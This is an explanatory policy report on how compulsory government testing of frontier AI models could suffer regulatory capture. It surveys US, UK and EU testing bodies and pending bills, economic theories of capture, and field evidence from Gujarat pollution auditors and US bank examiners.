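# Regulatory capture risks in compulsory government testing of AI models

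## What compulsory testing of AI models is and what capture means

Compulsory government testing of AI models requires the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems to let a public body, or private evaluators licensed by the government, examine their models for dangerous abilities. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Most government testing today happens under voluntary agreements with the developers. But the European Union has given its regulator a legal right to evaluate models, and several members of the US Congress spent 2026 drafting bills that would make testing mandatory.

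People have long worried about regulatory capture in schemes like this. A regulator that oversees only a few firms may hire from them, rely on them for information and come to share their views. If that happened to an AI testing body, the public would get safety certificates from an institution that served the companies it certified.

### What a test consists of

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specific serious harm, or help a person do it. Evaluators start from a threat, such as a criminal trying to break into a company's network or an untrained person trying to make a pathogen. They split the threat into steps and write tasks that stand in for those steps, because nobody can run the real thing. For the network attack, they may build a simulated network with planted weaknesses and record how far the model gets without human help. For the pathogen, they may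 ask two groups of volunteers to plan a laboratory procedure, one with the model and one with only a search engine, and compare the results. Evaluators call the difference between the groups "uplift".

The hard part of testing a model is finding out what it can do. A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, so testers want a version with the refusals switched off, and they give it tools and many attempts. If they make too little effort, the model gets a low score, just as a safe model would. The testers then compare the result with a risk threshold, which is the level of capability meant to trigger a safeguard, a delay or a refusal of release. In other tests, evaluators check the safeguards by trying to trick the version the public will get into helping with requests it is meant to refuse.

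An audit, by contrast, checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, the document in which it sets out which capabilities it treats as dangerous and how it will respond to them. The auditor reads records and interviews staff. A developer can pass such an audit with a weak framework if it followed that framework.

### Who tests now

In the United States, this work is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025. Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop noted in *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Its funding for 2026 is about $15 million. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the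 AI agency we need*, $10 million of this comes from Congress and the rest from a $10 million loan spread over two years. No frontier developer or other part of the federal government is legally required to listen to CAISI's staff.

CAISI therefore gets its access by agreement. In spring 2026 it signed deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Axios article *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the government had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new deals cover tests before and after a model's release.

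The value of such access became clearer a few months later, when the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which emerged from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government has thus already blocked a model even though no statute requires testing, and the testers did not make the decision.

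The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is larger than CAISI. Transformer put its funding at almost six times CAISI's, which works out to just under $90 million, and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. Like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers, but it has informal influence in government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, regulators draw on its findings, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

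Developers publish a "system card" or "model card" with each major model, describing the tests it went through. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is some evidence that UK AISI produces more than CAISI, but it is an imperfect measure because the developers decide what goes into the cards. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments, so outsiders cannot easily check how many evaluations it completes or how thorough they are.

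The third public tester, the EU AI Office, is part of the European Commission and is the only one of the three that can compel developers. Its powers come from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which it presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's documents do not show whether it complies, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can request access to the model through its programming interface or its source code. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask the developer to add safeguards or to restrict,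 withdraw or recall the model. Developers that do not comply can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A developer can put a model on the European market without waiting for the Office to examine it, so the powers do not amount to approval before release.

### Four arrangements

People speak of "mandatory testing" as if it were one policy, but the proposals hand out power in quite different ways.

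Developers in the United States and Britain currently give testing bodies access to their models voluntarily, and can later narrow or withdraw that access. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 keeps testing voluntary, as the headline of Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) indicates. The order directs agencies to write a framework through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the order expressly rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

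Under compulsory access, the developer must by law hand over the model for testing but may release it whatever the tester finds. The tester can publish its findings, issue a warning or complain to a more powerful body. No current measure fits this description exactly. The EU's regime resembles it until there is an adverse finding, when the Commission can use its powers over the market.

A stronger arrangement also lets the government delay or block a model's release. The clearest example is the American AI Security Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to share information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities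 that could enable serious cyber threats or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead without doing so if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that the government should do the testing because outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances, MeriTalk reported.

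In the last arrangement, compulsory audit by licensed evaluators, the government licenses private organisations and developers must hire one. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is an example. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, large developers must publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers must also retain an "independent verification organization" that continually judges whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines the acceptable level as one at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This leaves a very broad judgement to a private firm paid by the company it reviews. The drafters evidently saw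 the danger, because they require applicants for a licence to demonstrate independence from the AI industry and require the government to revoke the licence if that independence is compromised.

The evaluators could not stop a release. If one of them concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model by emergency order. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on such grounds.

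Illinois SB 315, a frontier safety law, is harder to classify. Trahan's office groups it with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as a target of the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, which would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. That puts SB 315 closer to disclosure and auditing than to testing by a government laboratory.

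| Measure | Who tests | What triggers the duty | Power over release | Legal status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies | Nothing; the developer consents | None | Issued; imposes no duty to submit models |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | First release of a covered model, or deployment after substantial modification | Delay of up to 60 days; release generally depends on NSA recommendations | Bill, in House committees |
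| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Private auditors and licensed evaluators | Training above 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue and AI spending | None for evaluators; emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary | Bill, in House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| EU AI Act | AI Office or experts it appoints | Doubt about compliance, or a suspected systemic risk | No approval before release; can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall | Law; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
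| Illinois SB 315 | Belongs to the disclosure and audit group | Frontier AI development | No release power among the functions the federal bill would take over | State law; the FRONTIER Act as introduced would preempt it |

Neither federal bill in the table has become law, and the November 2026 midterm elections have changed the prospects of both. Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump remains in office. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the Democratic majorities to press for frontier-safety rules, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation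 In The New Congress*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act has advanced the furthest, though it is still at an early stage. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's record *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that in September Obernolte still hoped for a November hearing and saw a chance of combining the bill with other AI bills for a December floor vote. By the end of November, Trahan was reworking the bill and might go forward without Obernolte. Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) that her revision of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, though she had not released the full text. Under that version, SB 315 would survive wherever it protects the public more than the federal rule does.

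Other proposals are less advanced. On the same day, Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of a SAFE AI Act with an outside check on developers' work, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. They were still asking for comments on the bill's text, according to Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a separate plan for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead the testing. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October, which MeriTalk summarised, goes further than the FRONTIER Act in one respect, by having government and independent experts test models continuously and requiring auditors to confirm before release that a developer meets federal safeguards.

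### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture is the steady turning of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, through that industry's own influence. One bad decision is not enough to show capture, and a regulator that does little because the legislature gives it no money is weak rather than captured. Political interference can also wreck a testing body without being capture. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over CAISI, a move that Transformer linked in part to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. This was political control. It would be evidence of capture if, say, a competing developer had engineered the removal, but Transformer did not report any such involvement.

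*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, distinguishes strong capture from weak capture. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, while weak capture reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it. If developers steer a testing body away from the products they least want tested, but it still finds serious flaws in the others and developers fix them, the capture is weak. If the body's tests find almost nothing, but its approval persuades hospitals and banks to drop their own checks, the public might be safer without it, and the capture is strong. A weakly captured body should be repaired, but a strongly captured one may need to be abolished, so policymakers need to know which kind of capture a critic is alleging.

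Cultural capture, a term the legal scholar James Kwak developed in the same volume, occurs when regulators adopt the industry's outlook through shared background, status or daily contact. It requires no bribe or promise of a job. An evaluator who trained alongside a developer's staff and respects their work may sincerely come to think their way of measuring risk is the sensible one. He may be right, so cultural capture is hard to show.

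For the same reason, agreement between a tester and a developer is not by itself capture. OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 lists vulnerabilities that UK AISI found in the model, so the two institutions presumably agreed on those findings. Developers usually agree when a tester demonstrates a working attack that their own engineers can repeat. A critic alleging capture would need further evidence, for example that UK AISI had dropped other findings after OpenAI objected to them. A public quarrel doesn't prove independence either, since a tester may fight a developer over details and give way on whether the model should be released.

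People who suspect that AI testing will go wrong usually have one of three routes in mind, the first of which is staffing. Few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the companies that build such models. For example, CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Movement between regulator and industry, the "revolving door", could affect testers' judgement, either because they hope for a future job in industry or because of the shared outlook that Kwak described. It also brings in the skill that testers need to check developers' claims for themselves.

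Testers' dependence on developers is another route to capture. Developers hold the unreleased model, the version without refusals and the training records. Under a voluntary agreement, a company embarrassed by a tester may deliver its next model late or with less information. A legal duty to give access would remove part of that threat, but the tester would still need the company's engineers to explain the material it received.

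The remaining suspicion is about the mandates themselves, because some of the largest developers want them. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a blueprint for federal law that OpenAI published on 2 June 2026. The blueprint would put the content of several state statutes, including SB 315, into a national rule, override the states, and strengthen CAISI. A company might ask for this because it fears what its models can do, or because one rulebook is cheaper to follow than fifty. It might also expect the rule to burden its competitors more than itself, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Rep. Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both the large developers and the safety advocates already support disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. He saw this overlap as a reason to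 expect quick progress, but someone worried about capture would want to know what each side expects to gain.

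## What economic theory predicts about testers and the firms they test

Economists have modelled regulatory capture since the early 1970s, mostly with oil companies, railways and utilities in mind. Their models show when an industry gains from buying influence over a regulator and what makes that influence expensive. The industry has to win over legislators in the older models and the regulator's own staff in the later ones.

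### Large stakes and a scattered public

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. People now cite the article as the origin of the idea of "regulatory capture", though Stigler never used that phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

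His explanation starts with the effort it takes a voter to follow policy. Quotas on imported oil were then costing Americans at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 each. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25, while the companies that shared the gains had good reason to study it, hire lobbyists and fund campaigns. A legislator who refused such favours to ten large industries would face organised opposition from all of them at the next election and win few votes from a public that hadn't noticed.

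Stigler's best evidence came from the limits every state set on the size and weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railway hauls were long, which left the railways less exposed to competition from trucks. His attempt to explain when states began licensing 11 occupations produced weaker evidence. More than half of his coefficients were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were not robust.

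Frontier AI partly fits this account. A few developers have a lot of money at stake in test results, while the risk from a badly tested model falls on everybody. But Stigler's voters ignore oil quotas because each loses only about $25. Someone who thinks a model could help a stranger make a pathogen has more at stake, and may join a group that campaigns about it.

*Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (Peltzman, 1976) turned Stigler's account into a formal model and developed his passing remark that using politics takes resources, which limits how much even the winning group can gain. In the model, an official wants support from both producers and consumers, and raises a regulated price until a further increase would lose as much support from consumers as it gained from producers. The resulting price falls between the monopoly price and the competitive price.

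In AI testing, the strictness of the tests takes the place of price in Peltzman's argument. His logic suggests that developers would get gentler tests than an attentive public would want, but not sham ones. It also suggests that testing would become stricter after an accident, when more people were watching.

### Paying a tester to stay quiet

Stigler and Peltzman left out secrets, but a testing body exists to find out things the legislature doesn't know. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, the working paper behind their well-known 1991 article, model this problem with a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. Congress doesn't, so a low-cost firm can pass for a high-cost one and keep the difference. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof of the firm's costs. It can show Congress the proof or claim to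 have found nothing, but it can't forge proof. A low-cost firm gains if the agency hides the proof, so it will offer the agency a share of that gain to do so.

The payment can take forms other than cash. Laffont and Tirole list the hope of a later job with the firm, personal friendships, the firm refraining from public criticism of the agency, and pressure from politicians whose campaigns the firm has funded. Because these are clumsy ways to pay someone, and some carry legal risk, a benefit worth one dollar to the agency costs the firm more than a dollar, written as 1 + λ in the model. Congress can keep the agency honest by rewarding it for reporting, provided that (1 + λ) times the reward is at least what the firm would gain from silence.

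Now put evidence of a dangerous capability in place of the proof of low costs. Suppose a tester finds something that would delay a release by 30 days, and the model would earn $10 billion a year. Thirty days of revenue is about $822 million. Call this the stake, S. A tester who reports the finding receives a reward R, in pay, promotion or reputation. One who hides it gives up R and runs a chance p of being caught and losing F, so the tester's price for silence is R + pF. The developer spends k dollars to deliver each dollar of benefit covertly (k is Laffont and Tirole's 1 + λ) and risks a penalty of its own, G. If detection comes too late to restore the delay, suppression pays when

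S > k(R + pF) + pG

Suppose the reward is worth $200,000, the chance of detection is 10%, exposure would cost the tester $5 million, k is 3 and the developer faces no penalty. The tester's price is then $700,000, and the developer pays $2.1 million to save $822 million. These inputs are invented, but the gap is so wide that no realistic salary or personal penalty would close it. To close it with rewards alone, the government would have to pay the tester more than $270 million for a single finding.

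| Change from the case above | Developer's gain from suppression | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $822 million | $2.1 million |
| Reward for reporting rises to $2 million | $822 million | $7.5 million |
| Chance of detection rises to 50% | $822 million | $8.1 million |
| Developer also risks a $300 million fine | $822 million | $32.1 million |
| $300 million fine and 50% chance of detection | $822 million | $158.1 million |
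| Delay lasts 3 days | $82 million | $2.1 million |
| Revenue arrives 30 days late, but none is lost | $78 million | $2.1 million |
| Tester cannot delay release, and its report stays secret | About zero | $2.1 million |

The $300 million fine is 3% of the model's yearly revenue, the maximum rate under the EU AI Act for developers of general-purpose models. Even that would not deter suppression here. The fine would have to be about $8.2 billion if the chance of detection were 10%, or about $1.6 billion if it were 50%. Penalties that large are possible for a company but not for a single employee.

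The stake is the least certain number in the calculation. It measures revenue rather than profit, and a model that launches a month late may earn the same money a month later. At 10% interest, delaying a year's revenue by 30 days costs about $78 million. But if a rival launches during those 30 days and keeps the customers it wins, the loss could exceed $822 million.

Laffont and Tirole expected Congress to respond mainly by shrinking the stake. In their model, Congress gives the firm weaker incentives to cut costs, so the firm has less to gain from hiding information. The public then pays a higher price because bribery is possible, even though no bribe is paid. An AI testing body could shrink the stake by starting tests long before the planned launch, so that a bad finding delays the launch by fewer days, or by letting the developer release the model with the dangerous function disabled.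 A cap on delays would also shrink the stake, but a three-day cap would leave only three days to fix whatever the tester had found.

### A tester without power to delay

If the tester has no power over release, the $822 million drops out of the calculation, leaving only the damage a bad report could do. If a published finding drove away customers worth 2% of revenue, the developer would lose $200 million a year and would still have ample reason to pay for silence. If the report stays confidential, the developer has almost nothing to gain from hiding the finding, and may even welcome the chance to fix the flaw before a criminal finds it.

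CAISI is close to this last position, because it has no statutory power over releases and the White House has stopped it from publishing its assessments. The theory predicts that developers have little reason to capture it as a tester. The same limits also leave the public with little protection from a developer that reads CAISI's report and releases the model unchanged.

In a companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1989), Laffont and Tirole argue more generally that limiting a regulator's instruments changes its incentive to side with an interest group. Giving a testing body power over model releases makes it more useful but also more worth capturing, so the legislature would need to strengthen the protections against capture at the same time. As the table shows, those protections cannot consist only of pay and personal penalties.

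Laffont and Tirole's model treats the agency's effort as fixed, so an agency that wants to help the firm must hide evidence it already has. This makes suppression look harder than it would be in AI testing, where the tester can avoid finding the evidence. If it tries 50 attacks on an AI model where 500 were needed, it can truthfully report that none succeeded. It has no document to hide, and an outsider reading the report would have trouble telling whether the AI model was safe or the test was too short. The chance of detection could be well below 10%.

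### Capture without payment

A developer can also weaken a tester by giving it too much to read. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this problem information capture. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2011), she observes that American administrative law doesn't limit how much information participants can send to an agency. Some legal doctrines reward excess, because an agency has to address the significant points that participants raise, and a participant who omits a point may be unable to argue it in court later. A company's lawyers therefore include everything. The agency falls behind, and groups with fewer staff give up.

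Reviews under the American AI Security Act would be vulnerable to being overwhelmed with documents, because the developer could go ahead with a release if the government missed its deadline. Twenty reviewers who each read 100 pages a day would get through 44,000 pages in a 30-day review with 22 working days. If a developer delivered 100,000 pages of accurate training records and test logs, they would have read less than half by the deadline. A fully candid developer might deliver the same 100,000 pages, so volume alone isn't evidence of intent. A page limit, or a duty to put the most worrying results first, would help in both cases.

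Cultural capture, which Kwak traced to shared background, status and daily contact, requires the company to do even less. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy, and seven named capture through status. Their answers show that people close to the field worry about it, but not that status has changed a tester's verdict.

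The suppression formula doesn't apply to a tester captured in this way. Penalties for hiding results don't deter him, because he isn't hiding any. When a result is ambiguous, he sincerely accepts the developer's explanation that the test was unrealistic, because he admires the engineers who gave it. The only remedy is to have someone who doesn't admire them help judge the results.

### Letting a third party in

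In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed adding a public-interest group to the relationship between regulator and firm. They thought regulators often get better results by cooperating with firms than by prosecuting them. But cooperation grows out of repeated contact and discretion, which also give a firm its best chance to win the regulator over. The group would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations with the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. Other groups could compete for its place if it became too friendly.

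In the suppression example, if the group's representative had the same price as the tester, the developer would have to pay another $2.1 million for silence. But a campaigning group may be far more expensive to buy than an individual employee, because it loses members and donors if it is seen to go easy on the industry. It also raises the chance of detection, and its right to sue means that the regulator can't quietly drop a case. The group's value against suppression comes from these effects, not from adding one more party to pay. It does less against information capture, since it would have to read the same 100,000 pages with a smaller staff.

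Secrecy is the main obstacle in AI. A report on how a model helps to make a pathogen is dangerous, and an unreleased model is worth stealing. A government could admit only people with security clearances, but few people have both a clearance and the skill to judge an evaluation, and many of those will have worked for developers. The group might instead see the test plan, the number of attempts and the final decision, without the dangerous details. That would catch a tester who stopped after 50 attacks, though it might not reveal one who misread the results.

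### Is AI unusually prone to capture?

Thomas Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI is especially vulnerable to capture, by which he means that organisations with economic or political power use regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites him for three features that make AI and other high-tech industries especially vulnerable: rapid innovation, the industry's advantage in information, and the concentration of resources in a few firms.

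Rapid innovation makes a tester depend on developers, since they are the first to know what a new model does and which old tests no longer work. But it also makes capture less valuable to developers. Stigler expected an occupation to gain more from licensing when its members stayed in it longer, because they would have more time to enjoy the protection. A developer that wins a favourable test in January may find that its next model, or a rival's, has made the test irrelevant by December. Rapid innovation is therefore a stronger reason to expect dependence than to expect a lasting, profitable bargain.

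The information argument is stronger, and Laffont and Tirole's model supports it. In the model, an interest group has more power when it wants inefficient regulation, and they measure inefficiency by how much more the industry knows than Congress does. But testing is meant to reduce that advantage, and sometimes does. UK AISI found vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6 and in Anthropic's models, and the developers then listed them in their own documents. Suppression in Laffont and Tirole's model depends instead on the gap between what the tester knows and what the legislature and public know. A government can narrow that gap by publishing results, and the Trump administration widened it when it stopped CAISI from doing so.

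Stigler conjectured that a more concentrated industry could put more resources into a campaign for legislation, since fewer members can leave the work to others. A few frontier developers can easily agree that tests should be short and confidential. They are less likely to agree on what the tests should measure, because a test of cyber skills hurts whichever company has the best model for hacking. Stigler also found that small firms had more weight in politics than in the market. For example, the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%.

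Metcalf's three features are therefore good reason for caution, but they don't show that AI is at greater risk of capture than other technical industries. Drug makers and aircraft manufacturers are also few and know more than their regulators. Showing that AI is unusual would require comparing it with those industries.

### When several groups push at once

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) goes further than Metcalf, describing capture by large AI companies and governments as extensive enough for policymakers to treat it as an emergency. R Street, a free-market think tank on the other side of politics, warns that efforts to regulate AI risk could let industry shape the rules to its own advantage.

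Developers aren't the only ones lobbying. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, expects pressure from teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies whose livelihoods AI threatens. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* noted during the 2023 Bletchley Park summit that smaller rivals of the largest companies were also asking governments to intervene. Safety groups want stricter tests, and security agencies want to know early what a model can do for a hostile state or for the agencies themselves. Accusations of capture are also a lobbying tool, and Wei and colleagues caution that some people who make them are serving their own interests.

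Stigler would have accepted much of this. He expected an industry to struggle when its opponents were also organised, and noted that states with many livestock farmers, who pay for veterinarians, were slower to license them. But opposing pressures don't always cancel out. Laffont and Tirole added to their model a group of environmentalists who want the firm to produce less because it pollutes. The firm wants the agency to hide proof that the firm's costs are low, while the environmentalists want it to hide proof that those costs are high, because a better-informed Congress would then order more output. Both therefore prefer that Congress stay uninformed, and the firm's profits rise when the environmentalists become better organised.

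In AI testing, a developer would like the tester to hide evidence that its model is dangerous, and a group opposed to all frontier models would like the tester to hide evidence that a model is safe. If both succeed, the public learns nothing from the tests. Laffont and Tirole warn, however, that their result depends on the firm having to stay in operation. If the government can shut the firm down, stronger environmentalists may well hurt it. Pressure from a rival group is therefore more likely to protect the public when someone can refuse a release.

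The reply that many groups compete for influence is convincing for the statute but much less so for the individual test. Bills and executive orders attract lobbyists from many sides, as did last summer's decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But no rival or safety group is present when an evaluator decides, under a confidentiality agreement, whether a strange result deserves another week of work.

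### How large the effect would be

A government can't use any of these models to estimate how much capture to expect. Laffont and Tirole prove that collusion lowers welfare and that the damage shrinks as covert payments become more expensive, but they don't estimate how expensive those payments are. They also predict that a well-designed system will have no bribes, so an absence of scandals would fit both their theory and the view that testers were never tempted.

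A disappointing safety record wouldn't prove capture either. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, model a company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. If the law sets a badly designed minimum for safety spending, the builder can cut its own effort and rely on what the law requires of the adapter, and overall safety falls even though the model includes no regulatory capture.

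The result of the worked example depends almost entirely on k, the cost of covertly delivering a dollar's worth of benefit. With the other numbers unchanged, suppression stops being profitable only when k passes about 1,170. Though that seems absurdly high for a bribe, many evaluators may exceed it, because an evaluator who would refuse any offer has in effect an infinite k. Nobody has measured k for AI testers, and economists can't deduce it from the size of the stakes. They have to observe what inspectors do when the company they inspect has something to offer them.

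## Experiments on who chooses and pays the inspector

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who hired and paid the auditors at some factories but not at others, then had someone else repeat the auditors' measurements.

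### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A 1996 High Court order requires Gujarat's more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's water and air pollution, and sent their findings to the state regulator. The court foresaw that auditors might go easy on their customers, so every audit team needed a new certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not keep a plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed a false report could lose its certificate.

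Audit prices suggested that these safeguards weren't working. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, or about $480, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and the researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to how closely auditors' readings matched these repeat tests, called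 back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the false readings were just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. The reform cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

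To check whether more honest auditors had simply volunteered for the reformed system, Duflo and colleagues compared reports from 15 audit firms that worked under both systems in the second year. The same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the reformed rules. A stricter comparison, which also adjusts for each plant's true pollution, found a difference in the same direction but with less certainty (p = 0.12).

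Plants in the reformed system also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group's about six months after the last audits. The drop came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The size of the drop also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reason to think those readings were real.

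The regulator's penalties explain why only the worst polluters cleaned up. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's power made up over 70% of the regulator's actions for plants polluting at more than ten times the limit, but fewer than 10% for plants below one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from a truthful audit. An AI developer would be in the same position if an accurate evaluation had no consequences for its model.

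### Which change did the work

Every plant in the reformed system got all four changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Testing every combination would require 16 groups, with only about 30 of the 473 plants in each. Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small even to test each change separately.

Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. The bonus probably made reports more truthful, but the researchers introduced it for all those auditors at once, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that changed for them that January. Back-checks may also have improved accuracy on their own. Firms that had recently had one became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because they realised that checks could happen there too.

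The researchers think the four changes depend on one another. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can accept a higher fee and keep inventing readings. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee doesn't cover laboratory costs. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment didn't test the changes separately, so a legislature that adopted only one could not cite Gujarat as evidence that it would work.

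### When the calendar picks the examiner

Some American banks change inspectors on a schedule while little else changes, which makes it possible to compare the inspectors. Banks chartered by a state have two supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The supervisors take turns examining each bank every 12 or 18 months, so that it doesn't face two examinations in the same year. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble).

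*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. The examiners take turns and the bank can't choose whose turn it is, so a consistent difference between their ratings must come from the examiners. Federal examiners made 62% of downgrades but only 45% of upgrades. The gap was widest in the rating of management, which leaves the most room for judgement.

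The gap could mean that the federal examiners were too harsh, but states with larger gaps also had more bank failures. Among individual banks, a one-standard-deviation increase in the gap was associated with a 40% higher chance of serious trouble later. The authors concede that showing leniency caused these problems would require further assumptions.

They tested three explanations for the leniency:

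- **Control.** State examiners may go easy on banks to protect local jobs and lending. This had the most support, as the gap grew by about half when state unemployment rose by one standard deviation.
- **Confusion.** State departments may lack the money or skill to find problems. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal ratings.
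- **Corruption.** Banks may have won over the examiners. The authors found no link between leniency and a state's record of corruption convictions. In the more lenient states, fewer examiners went on to jobs in finance, the reverse of what a revolving door would predict.

The evidence against corruption is weaker than the evidence for the gap. Agarwal and colleagues also used later jobs in finance as a sign of an examiner's skill. If skilled examiners are both stricter and easier to hire, their strictness could hide any favours by colleagues who wanted a job at a bank. In an earlier draft, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) wrote that regulatory capture could explain some of the differences between states.

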